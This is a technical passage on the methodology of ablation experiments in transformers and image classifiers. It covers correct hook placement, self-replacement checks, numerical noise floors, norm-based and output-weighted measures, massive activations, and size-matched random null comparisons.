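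The two sets of results were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057 and no overlap between the five most important heads under each method. The correct method ranked the heads almost identically on two separate halves of the data, so noise does not explain the disagreement. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap. The two models share an architecture, so the mismatch could be smaller in other architectures, but the same mixing occurs in any attention block with an output projection of this kind.

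### Three checks before the experiment

The most direct check is to record the projection's input with and without the hook. With the hook, the chosen head's slice should be zero and every other number should be unchanged. Huang's program runs this test before each experiment. The wrong hook fails the test because it leaves the projection's input unchanged.

A weaker test checks only whether the intervention changes the network's final output, and the wrong hook passes it. Dumas's software runs this test automatically when it loads a model, along with others that check that activations have the expected shape and that attention weights sum to 1. These tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day, but Dumas describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtler bugs.

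The experimenter should also remove the hook and confirm that the original output returns exactly. A forgotten hook would carry the ablation into later runs, including the next baseline. The code for *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), a study of seven language models, removes each hook even if the run crashes. In earlier versions of that code, the experimenter's hooks clashed with hooks that the software library had installed on the same layers, and the output sometimes became NaN ("not a number") without any error message. A test of whether NaN is greater than a threshold always returns false, so a gate would classify the module as inactive.

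The third check is a self-replacement run. The experimenter records the module's activation, runs the same input again, and writes the recorded value back to the same place. The output should not change beyond rounding error. This tests the recording, the storage and the write-back together.

Running the model with a hook that changes nothing is a less demanding test. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studies a model that reads images and text, using a hook that multiplies selected activations by a chosen factor. When the factor is 1, the hook returns the original activations, and the researchers confirmed that the model's output was bit-for-bit identical. This shows that installing the hook doesn't change the output, but it can't show that a recorded value would go to the right place, because the hook writes nothing.

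*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* contains an example of that error. The experimenter copied the residual stream from a run with a correct answer into a run with an incorrect one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's score returned, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning all. The average was close to 0 in LLaMA-2 13B. In StableLM-2 it was about 1 or higher at every depth, and 1.38 on one group of questions, although copying the stream at the first layer cannot supply what the later layers compute. StableLM-2 stored its layers under a different name, which shifted the recorded activations relative to the layers, so the code inserted nearly finished results at every layer. The study excluded StableLM-2 from its conclusions. A self-replacement run would probably have revealed the shift earlier, since putting a nearly finished result into an early layer should change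 the output even when both come from the same input.

Code that passes the checks on one kind of module may still fail on another, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests its code separately for attention heads, whole blocks and other kinds of component before including each kind in its experiments.

### The numerical noise floor

Whatever difference remains after a self-replacement run is the noise floor, the smallest change that the experiment can distinguish from rounding. Kousar and Zia passed their images through the full ablation program without changing anything, and compared the predicted probabilities with those of the ordinary model. They used the KL divergence, which for ordinary predictions p and new predictions q is

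KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y and is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. The self-replacement test gave a KL divergence of 8.0 × 10⁻⁷, and every predicted class stayed the same. A KL divergence of that size after an ablation would therefore not be evidence of an effect. This floor depends on the measure, so a gate based on relative change needs its own self-replacement figure, measured at the point where the gate reads the stream.

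Computers store a limited number of digits, so rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A graphics processor (GPU) normally adds in the same order when it repeats a job, but if the batch size changes, the software may divide the work differently and add in another order. The order can also depend on how much of a text the model processes at once and how much it reads from stored results.

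The company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). It got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. When the company changed the relevant calculations to add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Running the intact model twice can underestimate the noise floor. The two runs may match exactly, yet an ablated run in a larger batch may differ from both because of rounding. The intact, self-replacement and ablated runs should therefore use the same batch size, hardware, software version and number format.

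The number format can greatly affect reproducibility. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested language models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation across these settings of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and zero in FP32, which uses 32 bits. The answers ran to thousands of tokens, and one changed token can alter everything after it, so a gate that reads activations from a single pass is less affected. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time, which is practical for most ablation tests on small models.

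In BF16, numbers between 32 and 64 can only be multiples of 0.25. If a module adds 0.1 to the first number in the toy stream, 40.1 rounds back to 40 and the contribution disappears even in the intact network. One rounding step of 0.25 is also 0.6 percent of the stream's norm, which is uncomfortably close to a 1 percent gate.

A noise floor measured on one type of GPU also may not apply to another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that calculations unaffected by batch size can still give different results on different types of GPU. Its method removes this variation by restricting the model to one standardised arithmetic operation.

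### What a cut leaves behind or takes along

Many projections add a bias, a vector that is the same for every input and does not come from any head. Zeroing every head at the projection's input leaves the bias in place, whereas zeroing the block's returned output removes it too. If the bias in the toy block were (0, 1) and the heads supplied the other (0, 2), zeroing the heads would reduce the output from 3 to 1, and zeroing the returned output would reduce it to 0. Either can be the right test, but only zeroing the returned output removes the whole block.

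Skip connections, which carry the stream past each module, can cause a larger error. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) places hooks at three points in each layer. Two capture the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts before they join the stream, and the third captures the stream after the whole layer. Zeroing the third output also erases the contributions of all earlier layers. In the toy network, this would turn (40, 3) into (0, 0), a relative change of 100 percent, and any layer would pass the test. To remove a whole layer, the code should replace the layer's output with its input.

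The code must also select the right positions in the text. Software pads the shorter prompts in a batch to equal length, so the same position number may refer to different words in different prompts. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, the code was written for single-token answers, but Qwen2 1.5B split several answers into pieces. The measurements for that model came from the wrong position and showed no effect, which could easily be mistaken for a real negative result.

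When a language model generates text, it caches the keys and values from earlier positions and reuses them for each new token. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) points out that an intervention applied only during the prompt still affects the answer, because later tokens read the altered cache. To learn what a module does while the model writes its answer, an experimenter must leave the module intact during the prompt and ablate it only afterwards.

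The opposite error is to reuse a cache from the intact run, which restores some of the information the ablation should have removed. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives each intervention its own cache and reuses stored results only from positions before the altered one. This is safe in models where the computation at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, but it would not be safe for an ablation that covers the whole prompt.

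### Whole nodes and single paths

Even a correctly placed cut affects every later part that reads the module's output. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call this node ablation. They contrast it with edge ablation, which changes what one chosen later part receives from the module, and with branch ablation, which isolates a complete path from input to output. The number of complete paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so branch ablation is often impractical.

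In the earlier version of the toy network where a later module doubles A's contribution, removing A as a node reduces the output from 6 to 0. To cut only the edge from A to the later module, the code subtracts (0, 3) from that module's input and leaves the stream unchanged. The later module then adds nothing, but A's own 3 still reaches the output. Cutting the edge therefore measures only the part of A's effect that passes through the later module, whereas removing the node measures all of it.

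Ablating edges instead of nodes, or ablating at different positions, can change the conclusion about a published circuit. Researchers had identified a circuit in GPT-2 for the sentences about Mary and John, and had specified it as a set of edges at particular positions. When they ablated the nodes outside it, the model kept 87 percent of its preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside it at the specified positions, and the median score rose well above 100 percent, so the reduced network preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at every position consistently gave lower scores. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which it is defined, with edge ablation for a set of edges and position-specific ablation for a set of positions.

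An older method, used in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), falls between a node cut and an edge cut. It records where every head attends in the intact model, then zeroes one head while forcing the others to keep those attention patterns. Later heads can still copy different information because of the cut, but they cannot attend to different positions. An ordinary node ablation allows both changes, so it can show a larger effect for a head whose main role is to direct the attention of later heads.

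## Measuring the change in downstream activations

A correctly placed ablation gives two vectors recorded at the same point, the intact activation h and the ablated activation h′. The gate takes a single number computed from them. Two similar-sounding ways of computing it give results that differ by a factor of about 27 on the toy network.

### Change in norm and norm of the change

The change in norm, |‖h‖ − ‖h′‖|, is the difference between the lengths of the two vectors. The norm of the change, ‖h − h′‖, is the length of the vector you get by subtracting one from the other. Dividing either measure by ‖h‖ makes it relative. The 10 percent gate in the earlier examples used ‖h − h′‖ / ‖h‖.

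Zeroing module A changes the stream by the 7.5 percent found earlier, but reduces its norm by only 0.3 percent, from 40.11 to 40. An experimenter who compared norms would see almost no change, even though the network had lost its entire output.

The two measures differ because an ablation can turn the stream as well as shorten it. If θ is the angle between h and h′, then

‖h − h′‖² = (‖h‖ − ‖h′‖)² + 2‖h‖‖h′‖(1 − cos θ)

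The first term on the right comes from the difference in length and the second from the difference in direction. For module A the total is 9, and length accounts for only 0.01 of it. When a module's output is small and at right angles to the rest of the stream, a relative change of r alters the stream's length by a fraction of about r²/2. A module that just reaches a 10 percent gate therefore changes the length by about 0.5 percent. The two measures agree only when h and h′ point in the same direction.

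Neither measure shows whether anything uses what the module wrote, as in the earlier case of a module that added (6, 0). Normalisation complicates that case. Suppose a module B adds (8, 0), making the intact stream (48, 3). The table compares removing A with removing B, where "normalised" means after an RMSNorm with scaling factors of 1.

| Measure | Remove A | Remove B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change in norm | 0.2% | 16.6% |
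| Relative norm of the change | 6.2% | 16.6% |
| Relative norm of the change, normalised stream | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| Output without normalisation | 3 → 0 | 3 → 3 |
| Output with normalisation | 0.088 → 0 | 0.088 → 0.106 |

B has no direct effect on the output, but with normalisation it has an indirect one, because it lengthens the stream and so shrinks A's signal by about 17 percent. Measuring the change after normalisation gives a larger change for A than for B, and is closer to what later layers receive. But this measure still weights both numbers equally, and the output uses only one of them.

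An experimenter can also divide the effect by the size of the perturbation, and this choice can reverse a result. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, studied sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a sum of a few patterns, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Noël removed single latents from Google's Gemma-2-2B and measured how much the next-word predictions changed. Rarely active latents had 0.68 times the effect of a matched group from a random control dictionary, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of perturbation. Noël recommends the per-unit figure because the perturbations differed greatly in size. Their median norm was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. For a gate, the total effect is the more natural choice, because the effect per unit measures how sensitive the network is to a direction, even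 if the module barely writes in that direction.

### Where to read the stream

The further downstream the experimenter measures, the more the difference in activations includes later layers' responses to the ablation. By the last layer, the residual stream also contains the output of all the other modules, so the missing vector makes up a smaller share of it. The experimenter can also choose a later component that may use the module's output and measure how much that component's output changes.

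Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, treated every later layer as a reader in turn. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, ten school mathematics problems and recorded the stream h_l entering each layer l. They then ran the same problems again, skipped one layer s by passing its input straight on, and recorded the new stream h̄_l. For each layer l after s, they computed

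‖(h_(l+1) − h_l) − (h̄_(l+1) − h̄_l)‖ / ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖

The difference h_(l+1) − h_l is what layer l adds to the stream, so this measure is the relative change in that layer's contribution. Measuring the change in the stream itself would have combined changes in what later layers add with the direct loss of layer s's output, which is missing from every later state even if no later layer uses it.

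Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed what later layers contributed, whereas skipping one in the first half changed it much more. However, skipping late layers affected the predicted probabilities as much as skipping early ones. They concluded that late layers work mostly independently of one another, each refining the prediction of the next word.

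A gate on later layers' contributions would therefore fail many layers that the prediction depends on. In the toy network, a later module that reads only the first number adds the same vector whether or not A is present, so its contribution changes by 0 percent even though removing A makes the output disappear. A gate on the stream would detect the missing vector. But late layers in Llama, except for the last few, add less relative to the stream, so that gate would tend to fail them too.

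The choice of token position makes the problem worse. In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer at positions up to a random point in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect there, except for some layers at the very top. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and most Qwen 3 models showed a weaker version of it. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied a similar test to models of protein sequences and also found that skipping late layers usually had little effect on the remaining computation.

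Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Up to about layer 40, its layers depended little on what other layers had computed at earlier positions, but after that nearly all the earlier layers seemed to matter. An early module could therefore fail a test that measures activations at layer 20 but pass the same test at layer 45, so measuring at one layer is not enough to show that a module is inactive.

To find which later layers directly use a layer's output, Csordás and colleagues removed that layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread any further. This resembles cutting an edge in a graph instead of removing a node. It identified pairs of layers in which one builds directly on the other, some of them far apart. The method suits an experimenter who already has a particular later layer in mind, but it misses any influence that passes through a third layer.

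### The stream grows with depth

Late modules also face a larger denominator. When a layer adds f to the stream h, the new squared norm is

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·f + ‖f‖²

If f is at right angles to h, the middle term is zero and the stream still gets longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers the case where every layer adds an independent vector of norm 1. The expected squared norm after L layers is L, so the norm is about √L, and a new layer needs an output of about that size to overwrite the existing contents. Under these assumptions, the 25th contribution is 20 percent of the stream's norm and the 100th is 10 percent. With a gate at 15 percent, the 25th would pass and the 100th would fail, although both have norm 1.

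The norm of the residual stream grows faster across layers when module outputs point in the same direction as the stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, note that early in training this growth can be nearly linear in the number of layers. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the mean norm in LLaMA-3.2-1B rises from 9.26 at the start of the network to 941.86 near the end. A module that writes a vector of norm 2 would change the stream by about 22 percent at the start and 0.2 percent near the end.

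The small percentage partly reflects a real loss of influence. Figliolia and Millidge point out that each layer reads a normalised stream, and that the same vector turns a long stream much less than a short one. Late layers could compensate by writing larger vectors, but they would need larger weights, which training usually penalises. However, the percentage describes the whole stream, and a late module can change that very little while still supplying everything in the one direction that the output uses, as A does.

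For the same reason, similar states at successive layers do not show that the layers are idle. If every layer adds a new vector of norm 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones, the states after 30 and 31 layers still have a cosine similarity of √(30/31), or 0.98. *From Words to Amino Acids* nevertheless cites such similarity as further evidence that late layers make only small refinements. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, combine the similarities across a whole network into one score, which roughly counts the distinguishable states the stream passes through. In the ideal case where every update is new, the score stays below 2 however deep the network is. Fifteen of the 16 language models they tested scored lower than this ideal case. They attribute the lower scores largely to correlated updates and do not treat them as evidence of unused layers.

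### A few channels can dominate the norm

The entries of the stream, also called channels, can differ greatly in size. Many transformers have massive activations, which are extreme values in a few channels on a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these values through several models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks, the fourth block creates them and the 62nd cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to those channels, so the values pass through most of the network nearly unchanged.

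Squaring makes their dominance greater. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, measure each channel's share of the squared norm as

p_i = v_i² / ‖v‖²

In the toy stream (40, 3), the first channel's share of the squared norm is 1,600 / 1,609, or 99.4 percent. Mao and colleagues found massive activations of about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. On a token with one such value, a module that writes a vector of norm 2 into other channels changes the stream by at most 0.5 percent. Removing the block that creates the massive activation changes the stream by nearly 100 percent on that token, which would hide the block's other effects.

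*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) argues that a channel can grow very large without much effect on what the next block computes, because normalisation makes direction matter far more than scale. This is true if the whole stream grows in proportion, but if a single channel grows, the effect depends on what the next block uses. In the earlier RMSNorm example, doubling the first number halved the output, although it changed the stream's direction by only about 2 degrees.

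One remedy is to leave the dominant channels out of the norm. Another is to divide each channel by its usual variation across inputs before computing the norm, but this gives unused channels that barely vary the same weight as the rest. Either way, the channels have to be found separately for each model. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random starting points, and the copies shared none of their top three channels. In a much smaller model with 51 million parameters, removing the largest channel changed the token's root mean square by only about 5 percent. Some models may therefore not need a correction, which can be checked by first calculating the shares p_i.

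### Pooling over tokens and inputs

A test on real text produces one pair of vectors for each token of each input. Averaging the relative changes of individual tokens and computing one relative change for all the vectors joined together can give very different results, because massive activations usually fall on the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gahtan and colleagues found that the norm at the first position peaked at 310 times the usual size. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the first with a norm of 310 and the rest with a norm of 1, and an ablation changes every token except the first by 20 percent. The first method gives 19.8 percent and the second gives 0.6 percent.

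A single token can badly distort a pooled figure. Noël found that including the first position changed an autoencoder's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations, where 1 is a perfect match and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average. It is safer to compute the relative change for each token before pooling, and to leave out the first token and any special markers unless the module is supposed to act on them.

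The experimenter then has to decide how to combine the per-token figures. The table shows four summaries for three possible patterns over 1,000 tokens.

| Relative change | Mean | Median | 99.5th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% on every token | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 50% on ten tokens, 0.1% on the rest | 0.6% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% on one token, 0.1% on the rest | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

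The mean change across tokens suits a module that acts everywhere, but it can hide one that acts rarely and strongly. Csordás and colleagues used the maximum because some late layers might be needed only occasionally, when a problem calls for a deep computation. However, a single odd token can determine the maximum, and testing more tokens can raise it but never lower it. A high percentile is a reasonable compromise if the experimenter fixes it in advance and has enough tokens above it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) similarly averages over the 2 percent of tokens on which an attention head has its largest direct effect.

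Choosing tokens by each module's own activity can distort comparisons between modules. A latent is usually tested by removing it at the token where it is most active, but that token often differs between autoencoders trained on the same model. In Noël's experiments, the choice of token accounted for 67.4 percent of the variance in measured effects, more than the latent, the autoencoder and their interaction combined. On Gemma-2-2B, apparent differences between autoencoders in the effects of particular latents made up 7.6 percent of the variance when each autoencoder was tested on its own tokens, but nearly zero when all were tested on the same tokens. The experiments covered only latents in two Gemma models, but it is easy to take the same precaution with heads and layers by testing every module on the same tokens and reporting how many were used.

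Averaging over inputs can also hide a module's effect. If a module works on only one of ten tasks, a 30 percent change on that task averages out to 3 percent over all ten. Pooling within each task first makes the effect easier to detect.

### Ablation changes the normalisation scale

Normalisation layers compute their divisor afresh in the ablated run. Removing a module therefore rescales everything else in the stream, including contributions that the experimenter did not touch. Rushing and Nanda described this for the final normalisation layer in 2024. A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next word before turning scores into probabilities. If no later component intervenes, removing an attention head changes the correct word's logit by

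Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, logit is the original score, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. The first term is the rescaling of the original score, and the second is the rescaled loss of the head's own contribution.

If the toy network's output counts as a logit, the formula exactly describes the effect of ablating module B. B's direct effect is zero, so the second term is zero. The division alone raises the output by 20 percent, from 0.088 to 0.106, because S/S′ is 48.09 / 40.11, or about 1.20.

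Rushing and Nanda found the same tendency in a trained model, Pythia-160M. They ablated one head in the last layer and measured S/S′ on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66 percent of these tokens with resampling, 98.75 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zeroing. They suggest that the head's output usually points the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the stream's vector. Normalisation then amplifies the scores that remain, which makes it one source of self-repair.

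To measure the rescaling separately, the experimenter can repeat the ablation with every divisor frozen at its value from the intact run. The difference between the two ablation runs shows how much of the effect depends on recomputing the divisors. If a module's effect nearly vanishes with the divisors frozen, the module probably acts like B, mainly by changing the stream's length.

### A norm weighted by the output

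Changes in activations are only a moderate guide to changes in behaviour. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested two models that combine ordinary attention with cheaper alternatives. It compared how much each layer changed the stream with how much accuracy fell when researchers ablated parts of that layer. The correlation was 0.547 in the Qwen model and 0.265 in the Falcon model, so the size of the change accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in lost accuracy in Qwen and 7 percent in Falcon.

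Reading the change at the model's output removes one source of error, because it ignores anything that never reaches the prediction. The plain norm of the change in logits is still a poor measure, though. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities untouched, and large changes among words that the model would never choose may not matter either. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a norm that allows for both. If v_i is the change in word i's logit and p_i is the word's probability in the intact model, then for one token

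E(v) = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)², with v̄ = Σ p_i v_i

The calculation averages the changes in the logits, weighting each word by its original probability, and subtracts that average from every change. It then squares the differences and averages them with the same weights. The result is the variance of the logit changes under the model's own prediction, which Gong and colleagues average over tokens and inputs. They call it a Fisher norm because the weights come from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes.

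Suppose a model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An ablation that adds 5 to both logits has a plain norm of 7.1 and an output-weighted score of 0, which is correct because the probabilities have not changed. An ablation that lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1 has a plain norm of only 1.4. The weighted average change in the logits is −0.2, and the output-weighted score is 0.96.

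For small changes, half the score approximates the KL divergence between the intact and ablated predictions. In the second case, half the score is 0.48 and the true divergence is 0.47. The approximation can fail badly for large changes. If an ablation adds 10 to the logit of a word with an original probability of 0.0001, the word's probability rises to 0.69. The KL divergence is 1.16, but the score is only 0.01 because its weights come from the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore present the link to KL as one that holds for small changes. An experimenter who already has both sets of logits can also compute the KL divergence with almost no extra computation.

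Gong and colleagues used the norm to search GPT-2 small for eight attention heads that earlier research had identified as backups, components that take over when others fail. They scored the search by how often it ranked a true backup above another head, so random guessing would score 0.5. The plain norm of the logit changes scored 0.905 and the output-weighted norm scored 0.941. Freezing the normalisation divisors as well raised the score to 0.983. Most of the success came from comparing each head's effect before and after other heads were removed, and the weighting added a modest improvement.

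An output-weighted gate needs no labelled answers, but the ablated run has to continue to the end of the network. It would have detected the late layers in Llama 3.1 70B that change the prediction without changing what later layers add. It would also give module B a score of zero in a network without normalisation. The score is unsigned, so an ablation that improves the model's predictions can score as highly as one that worsens them.

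## Comparing the result with random perturbations, random components and untrained networks

A module with random weights almost always writes a non-zero vector to the residual stream, and removing any such vector changes the stream. The module can therefore pass a norm gate without having learned anything. In the earlier example where every layer adds an independent vector of norm 1, the first 99 layers would all pass a 10 percent gate, even though the example involves no training.

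A random disturbance can also change a network's predictions, so measuring the change at the output is not enough. The experimenter also needs to know how large the change would have been if the module were not special. Three comparisons help, each addressing a different explanation for the change.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Size-matched null | The network, and the size and entry point of the perturbation | Any disturbance of that size at that point would do as much damage |
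| Matched random components | The network, the task and the ablation method | Any similar component would have as large an effect |
| Untrained networks | The architecture, the inputs and the measure | The architecture and the inputs give this result without training |

### Building a size-matched null

Kousar and Zia build their nulls from the real perturbation δ, which they get from mean ablation. For the shuffled null, they leave the block running and add the entries of δ in a random order, which keeps the norm the same. They draw one order for each block and use it for every image and position. For the sign-flip null, they keep every entry in its own channel but reverse the signs of about half of them, chosen at random. Both constructions also work for zero ablation.

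A toy stream with four channels instead of two shows how the nulls behave. Module A adds 3 to the second channel, the output is still that channel's value, and the damage is the distance between the output and 3. Zeroing A adds (0, −3, 0, 0) to the stream and does 3 units of damage. Shuffling these four entries at random leaves the −3 in the second channel one time in four, so the shuffled null does 0.75 units of damage on average. The content effect is 3 − 0.75 = 2.25.

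The sign-flip null fails in this example. It adds either −3 or 3 to the second channel, so the output becomes 0 or 6 and the damage is 3 either way. The content effect is therefore 0, even though the output depends entirely on A.

The shuffled null can fail too. Suppose a module adds 1 to each of nine channels and the output is their sum. Shuffling nine equal numbers leaves them the same, so the shuffled null changes the output by 9, just as the real ablation does. With random sign flips, the numbers mostly cancel out, and the average size of the change is only about 2.5. Real outputs rarely match either extreme, but the two examples are a good reason to run both nulls. Kousar and Zia treat the sign-flip null as a check on the shuffled one, because sign flips leave about half of the real perturbation's entries unchanged.

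This comparison is useless for a gate that reads the stream immediately after the module, because the null is constructed to produce exactly the same relative change there as the real ablation. The experimenter has to measure the effect further downstream or, better, measure behaviour.

### Single blocks in five image classifiers

Kousar and Zia tested the blocks that move information between image patches in three sizes of MambaVision, and the attention layers of two classifiers without Mamba layers, Swin-T and DeiT-Small. They averaged the shuffled null over ten random orders for each block and measured accuracy on 50,000 images. The losses and content effects below are in percentage points.

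| Model | Average loss from removing one block | Largest content effect, ignoring sign | Blocks with a significant content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision, smallest | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1 of 12 |
| MambaVision, medium | 0.21 | 0.33 | 2 of 12 |
| MambaVision, largest | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1 of 15 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 8 of 12 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 7 of 12 |

The content effects in MambaVision are small partly because removing one of its blocks does little damage. A block whose removal lowers the score by 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. MambaVision's content effects look more like Swin-T's when scaled by the damage from removal.

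Averaging over blocks would have hidden much of this. In Swin-T, the real ablation did significantly more damage than the null in six blocks and significantly less in two. These effects partly cancel, so the average difference is only 0.07 points.

Much of a block's measured importance may come from the size of the perturbation, even when the block has a clear content effect. Removing the second attention layer of DeiT-Small reduced performance by 9.66 points, while the shuffled null reduced it by 5.44. A random disturbance of the same size would therefore be expected to cause more than half of the loss.

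Comparing an ablation with random perturbations can overturn its conclusion, as block L2B4 in the smallest MambaVision model shows. Removing L2B4 lowered performance by 1.13 points, more than removing any other block, so an ordinary ablation study would rank it as the most important. But the shuffled null lowered performance by 1.29 points and the sign-flip null by 1.35. Neither null differed significantly from the real ablation after correction for testing 12 blocks.

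L2B4 ranks first because its ablation makes the largest perturbation, about 30 percent of the stream's norm, at a point where the network is easily disturbed. Across the model's six attention blocks, the damage from the null rose almost linearly with its size, by about half a point for every extra 10 percent of the stream's norm. The network is much less sensitive at the Mamba blocks. Removing the attention block L2B5 or the Mamba block L2B1 changes the stream by about 19 percent, so a norm gate would score them alike, but removing L2B5 does 0.58 points of damage and removing L2B1 does 0.08.

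All the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks within each stage of the network, so the experiment can't show whether the sensitivity comes from a block's type or its position. It also doesn't show that L2B4 computes nothing useful, since removing all the attention blocks together does far more damage than the corresponding null.

The result of this comparison also depends on the measure. Only one block in this model differed significantly from its shuffled null in accuracy, but almost every block did in the log-probability of the correct class. One block, L3B3, did more damage than its null when measured by accuracy and less when measured by log-probability. To resolve this, Kousar and Zia checked where the correct class ranked among all 1,000 classes, which does not change if the model only becomes more or less confident. L2B4 and its two nulls worsened a logarithmic measure of that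 rank by nearly the same amount (0.0238, 0.0235 and 0.0229). Kousar and Zia concluded that the differences in log-probability mostly reflected changes in confidence.

The result also depends on the inputs. On 10,000 images with added noise, removing the first Mamba block caused a drop 4.07 points larger than its null did. On clean images, the difference was only 0.08 points and not significant. Four of the 12 blocks had significant content effects under noise, four under JPEG compression and five under blur, but none did when the contrast changed. Kousar and Zia kept the reference means from clean images, so part of each perturbation came from the change of inputs. Even so, a block that seems no more important than its null on clean images may matter more on noisy ones.

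### One random draw can mislead

In the four-channel example, a single random order gives a content effect of either 0 or 3, never the average of 2.25. The measured effect can vary almost as much in real blocks. For the first block of Swin-T, Kousar and Zia found a content effect of 1.65 points with one random order but only 0.32 with ten.

Even ten random orders may be too few for that block. The damage from its null had a standard deviation of 1.32 points across orders, so the average of ten has a standard error of 1.32 / √10, or about 0.42, which is larger than the content effect. The published 95 percent interval of 0.08 to 0.57 covers variation between images but not between random orders, so it understates the uncertainty. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 175 orders.

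Most blocks need far fewer draws. In the smallest MambaVision model, the standard deviation across orders was only 0.03 to 0.08 points per block, but the content effects there are also small. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks appeared to have a content effect after one draw but not after ten. A sensible procedure is to start with ten draws, calculate the standard error, and add more draws if the error is large compared with the effect.

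Each draw takes one extra run, and all the runs can share the computation before the ablated block. Kousar and Zia ran one real ablation and six nulls on all 50,000 images in 14 minutes on modest hardware.

### When the null is unnatural

Shuffling can move a large value into a normally quiet channel, which may disturb the network more than the real ablation does. In the first attention layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled null reduced performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation reduced it by only 1.4. A negative content effect this large is a reason to suspect the null before drawing any conclusion about the layer.

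The sign-flip null avoids this problem because every channel keeps its usual magnitude. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two nulls ranked the blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.91. This agreement and the earlier resampling results make it unlikely that unnatural shuffles explain the small content effects in that model. Resampling can't replace the null, though, because its perturbations are larger.

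An experimenter can check for the problem in advance by measuring how much of the perturbation falls in a few channels. In five blocks of the smallest MambaVision model, the top 1 percent of channels held 11 to 29 percent of the perturbation's squared norm. Shuffling did more damage than sign-flipping in four of those blocks.

The perturbation can be much less concentrated than the module's output. In L2B4, the top 1 percent of channels held 20 percent of the output's squared norm but only 2.6 percent of the perturbation's, because mean ablation leaves the constant part of the output in place. With zero ablation, the perturbation is the whole output, so shuffling would move far more of the squared norm into channels where the output is normally small.

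Neither null matches the direction of the real perturbation, and later layers may be especially sensitive to the directions in which a module usually writes. A positive content effect shows that the real perturbation did more damage than a random one of the same size, but not that the module's output carried useful information or that training shaped the module.

### Matched random components

When an experimenter ablates every head in a network and reports those with the largest effects, some will appear important by chance. Heads in certain layers may also have large effects whatever they do.

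Selecting the heads with the largest measured effects can produce an impressive result by chance. If the measurements for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small were only random noise, the top five would still average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero, but the same five would average about zero on new data. The experimenter should therefore choose heads on one set of examples and measure their effects on another.

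*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* applies this procedure to the word-copying task described earlier. Huang split 200 examples in half and zeroed each head in turn, using the first half to select the five heads whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the correct word. Three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. On the second half, removing one of these heads reduced the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.353 to 0.474.

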